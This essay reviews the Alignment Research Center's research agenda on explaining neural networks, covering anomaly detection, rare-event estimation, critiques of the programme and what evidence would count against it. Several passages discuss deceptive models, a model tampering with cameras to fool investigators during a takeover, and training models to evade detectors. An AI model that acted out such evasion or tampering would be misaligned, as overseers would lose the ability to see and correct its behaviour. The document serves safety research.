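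A single rare, harmless mechanism that is missing from the sample would seldom cause a false alarm, but many of them together could cause a lot. If there were a million such mechanisms, each with a one in a million chance of appearing on a given input, a sample of a million inputs would miss about 37 per cent of them, and about 37 per cent of new inputs would raise a false alarm. Filan had a similar worry, since something new is always happening in the world. Xu hoped that a model handles most new situations with familiar kinds of reasoning, which would keep the number of mechanisms small.

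Xu thought the easier version, even if it worked, might catch only some deceptive models and would not help much with eliciting latent knowledge. He wanted a detector that still worked when the AI had to respond to events unlike anything in training. He thought ARC would most likely solve neither version, but would probably solve both if its ideas were right, which may explain why the easier problem had little appeal as a goal in itself. He put the chance of everything working out roughly as hoped at one in seven, over about five years.

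### From language models to simpler networks

According to Matolcsi, one of ARC's main goals in the second half of 2024 was to explain small networks that solve algorithmic tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. He says ARC chose these tasks largely to postpone the problem of *empirical regularities*, which are facts that a network has learned from its data but whose causes lie outside it. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, but its weights don't explain how Barack Obama became president. In an algorithmic task, the inputs and correct answers are exactly defined, so in principle the network's success can be fully explained.

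ARC's first experimental paper came out in October of that year, after work Gabriel Wu did while visiting ARC. Search methods beat the method closest to ARC's theory. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk he gave a year later, Hilton explained that ARC still had theoretical reasons to think methods using a model's internals would win eventually, and that it thought it would ultimately need them. But it went "back to basics" and turned to networks even simpler than a one-layer language model.

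ARC therefore kept the aim behind activation extrapolation but dropped the benchmark and the method that had lost. Hilton did not say when ARC decided this or which alternatives it considered, such as adding hidden triggers to the benchmark.

Hilton explained that ARC chose random weights so that it could start without the structure that training adds and introduce it gradually. One of the first problems was to estimate how often a one-layer ReLU network has every output switched on. ARC's method went through the outputs one at a time, updating a polynomial approximation after each. In tests, adding terms to the polynomial reduced the method's error slightly faster than adding samples reduced the error of random sampling. Hilton warned that this comparison counted one term as equal to one sample, although a term takes more computation.

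Another of Hilton's reasons, this one about fidelity, was that the matching sampling principle connects explanations directly to a use in safety. Under the principle, an explanation is good if it enables accurate estimates. ARC had previously tried to define a good explanation through abstract conditions, such as how much surprise it removes, and had found it hard to say why any particular condition was necessary.

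The new problems were also easier to work on. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is by a physicist who had struggled to connect ARC's earlier ideas with experiments on real models. After two weeks there, he praised the new agenda for having both a clear route to safety and solvable toy problems. An ARC researcher wrote that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since 2022. Michael Winer writes on ARC's website that ARC can give problems of this kind to academics who each know a different type of computation.

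These are good reasons for choosing the problems, but they are weaker evidence that solving them will help with the worst case. Progress may have been fast because random networks lack the structure that makes trained networks hard.

### Anomaly detection moves to the back burner

In 2023, Xu called mechanistic anomaly detection ARC's main approach to making explanations useful for alignment, and thought that using explanations was unlikely to be the part of ARC's plan that failed. But in a more recent list of what the plan requires, Winer marks mechanistic anomaly detection as optional. He writes that it is mostly on the "back burner" while ARC works out why models get a low loss. He says the idea still has neither a well-defined conjecture nor serious evidence behind it. He cannot explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

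Christiano gives a different reason in *Returning to ARC*. He says ARC has not spent much time on anomaly detection recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. Both reasons could be true. If Christiano is right, anomaly detection should become easier to pursue once ARC can find explanations, but if the missing definition is the real obstacle, ARC could succeed at everything it is working on now and still not know how to build a detector.

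In a comment on the post, Christiano described what ARC could do without anomaly detection. A developer could ask an estimator for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That probability should rise sharply when a model begins to take over, but it would stay low if the model could fool the investigators too, as when someone swaps the diamond and tampers with the camera. To cover that case, ARC would have to define good outcomes by what causes people's observations, which Christiano accepts it has yet to do. He thinks the simpler question would provide most of what ARC wants, but ARC has still put off the problem that the SmartVault was meant to illustrate.

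### The case for experiments now

By April 2024, Erik Jenner and his collaborators had published a list of experiments on anomaly detection that did not depend on ARC's theory. They supported ARC's search for a definition but argued that researchers could already build benchmarks, because backdoors, adversarial images, quirky models and Redwood's datasets all have known answers. They hoped a standard collection of examples would partly make up for the missing definition.

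They expected several benefits from this. Very few people were working on the problem, so ordinary machine-learning methods should produce steady improvements. Experts in backdoor detection and similar fields could contribute even if they weren't interested in catastrophic risk. The results would also provide baselines for any algorithm that eventually came out of ARC's theory.

Jenner and his collaborators also wanted to use the benchmarks to evaluate interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside networks. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are hard to judge by whether their features make sense to people. A researcher could instead run a simple detector on a model's raw activations and then on the autoencoder's features, to see whether the features improve detection. EleutherAI later ran such tests on Llama and found no improvement.

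Researchers wanted the tasks to get harder over time. For measurement tampering, they asked for new tasks about as difficult as Redwood's function correctness dataset, on which no technique had beaten the baselines. But they also wanted strong reasons to think each task was solvable, so that if one proved unsolvable, it would be "a big blow to measurement tampering detection as a whole". They also proposed using many benchmarks that each isolate a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them.

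Some of the proposals from Jenner and his collaborators would bring back an adversary. Researchers could fine-tune a model to evade a detector, or search for inputs that fool the detector. They could also train a model against a detector's score to find out whether the model stops tampering or just learns to avoid detection. Jenner's group thought such attacks might be useful as conservative tests.

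The researchers also listed reasons not to do this work. Every benchmark with known answers might be a poor substitute for realistic cases, and it could be hard to tell whether one is. Other safeguards might be enough in the short term, with something like ARC's approach needed later. Real applications may also offer information that a general benchmark leaves out, such as failed attempts at tampering. The most successful technique on Redwood's datasets relied on such attempts.

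Xu and Jenner's group both expected simple methods to be strong competitors. Xu thought this made progress hard to measure, while Jenner's group saw strong baselines as an advantage for testing interpretability and wanted harder tasks that simple methods could not solve. EleutherAI's results partly support both views. Its arithmetic tasks were too easy to show whether a mechanistic method adds anything. Jenner's group had also asked for tasks that there was good reason to think solvable. The tasks on which every detector did badly did not meet this condition, so the failures were hard to interpret.

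### Matolcsi's judgement and the replies

Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he had become sceptical of its agenda, as he explains in the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He puts the full plan's chance of success at about zero, and reports that people at ARC usually said 10 to 20 per cent. He compares the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another plans the road in New York.

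He praises the 2024 experiments but calls them a negative result for ARC's methods. He still sees some value in empirical work on rare failures with simpler tools, but he has more hope for anomaly detection. He thinks it would not solve the worst case but might yield techniques worth having alongside other safety methods. ARC later chose the opposite, pursuing estimation and postponing anomaly detection.

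Matolcsi's main objection to the order of the work is that ARC kept putting off empirical regularities. An explanation-finding algorithm must accept as a brute fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". But it must not accept "the model behaves well when we ask it to" in the same way, because deception could produce that pattern. It also can't try to explain everything. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing gravity as the connection between them. An algorithm that rewards deeper explanations could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the model's deceptive reasoning. Matolcsi feared that ARC would fail to solve this problem, and that working on algorithmic tasks would let it avoid finding out.

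The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections to the center's plans. In the comments, one person argued that gradient descent already learns which facts to memorise and which to derive from general patterns, without anyone drawing a line between them, and that a well-designed search for explanations might learn to do the same. Matolcsi replied that training only has to find something that performs well, whereas the search for explanations must reliably expose scheming even where scheming makes no difference to performance.

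An ARC researcher gave a different defence. In this researcher's personal view, the strongest case for the work was that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would very probably be useful for something, even if neither rare-event estimation nor anomaly detection succeeded as planned. The two applications helped show that the framework could matter, and ARC could revise them. Matolcsi replied that even this goal would run into empirical regularities, and asked for an example of a goal that would not.

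After discussing it with others, the researcher conceded that he was "basically right" about any realistic use in alignment. The researcher still thought it easier to work out what an explanation is first, because that would make the problem of empirical regularities more concrete, but agreed that ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent. ARC does not seem to have done much of this. Winer later wrote that ARC had spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, and that in recent months the problem had become a series of well-defined questions that ARC had not yet got around to.

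This account is limited because much of what is public about ARC's reasoning in 2023 and 2024 comes from Matolcsi. He volunteered to write about the agenda while he worked there, but kept postponing it because he could not describe Christiano's and Xu's views in a way that sounded right to them. He thinks this is a large part of why ARC published so little about its plans, and he warns that his posts may still misrepresent their views.

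### What would count as a reason to stop?

The 2024 result was unlikely to change ARC's mind, because a crude first method might well lose even if the programme were sound. Suppose a researcher gives the programme a 10 per cent chance of success, and thinks such a method would lose 80 per cent of the time if the programme will work and 95 per cent of the time if it won't. The loss then lowers that chance only to 8.6 per cent.

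Christiano does not think low odds alone count against the work. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. He estimates that the next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 to 19.6 per cent, and considers that better than almost any other option. He also gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and wants a backup that does not depend on how training generalises. A researcher who reasons this way would need evidence that the plan cannot work, or that something else would be better, before abandoning it.

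The people involved have each described evidence that would matter to them:

| Source | What would change the assessment | Threshold or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center website | More pessimism about whether the theory is tractable | None |
| Winer, Alignment Research Center | Continued failure on simple examples of structure | None |
| Christiano, *Returning to ARC* | Failure of the bet that explanations are findable; he would also drop any method that scales worse than training | If the bet fails, ARC may well know within 6 to 12 months |
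| Jenner and collaborators | A task proves unsolvable despite strong reasons to think it solvable | None |
| Matolcsi, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* | One method explains several networks that solve different algorithmic tasks | None, but the result itself is fairly specific |

None of the researchers in the table commits to stopping if a specific result fails to appear by a set date. Christiano comes closest. He calls ARC's work a "falsifiable technical bet" and forecasts that failure would become apparent in 6 to 12 months, but he does not commit to stopping then or say what failure would look like.

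A counterexample could also disprove ARC's basic premise that every surprising pattern has a reasonably short explanation. Xu told Filan that ARC looks for counterexamples, and that the closest it had found was Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If nth powers were scattered at random, the expected number of solutions with c near m would be roughly proportional to m²/mⁿ. For n = 4, the sum over all m is finite, so having few or no solutions is unsurprising. For n = 3, the terms shrink only as 1/m and the sum is infinite, yet there are no solutions.

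The known explanation for n = 3 is essentially the proof, which is long. But the total grows so slowly that the absence of solutions becomes surprising only after a very long search, so Xu thought a long explanation was just barely permissible. He was unsure whether the case counted for or against ARC. Matolcsi mentions another awkward case, the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. Neither case is decisive without a formal measure of how long an explanation is.

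Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks are a clearer test, and both sides take it seriously. Matolcsi wrote that a single method for explaining several of them would leave him "extremely impressed and surprised" and give him hope for more realistic cases. Explaining just one task would also impress him, but he would want to see the details before changing his view much. Christiano says that explaining the AlgZoo models, which cover several such tasks, would be a huge milestone. He says ARC cannot yet do this even for the simplest networks.

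Failure on these networks would be easier to interpret than success. A method that explained them all might still fail to handle facts learned from real data, as Matolcsi fears. But in a later comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher accepted that if ARC fails on purely computational systems, it will not be able to attribute the failure to empirical regularities.
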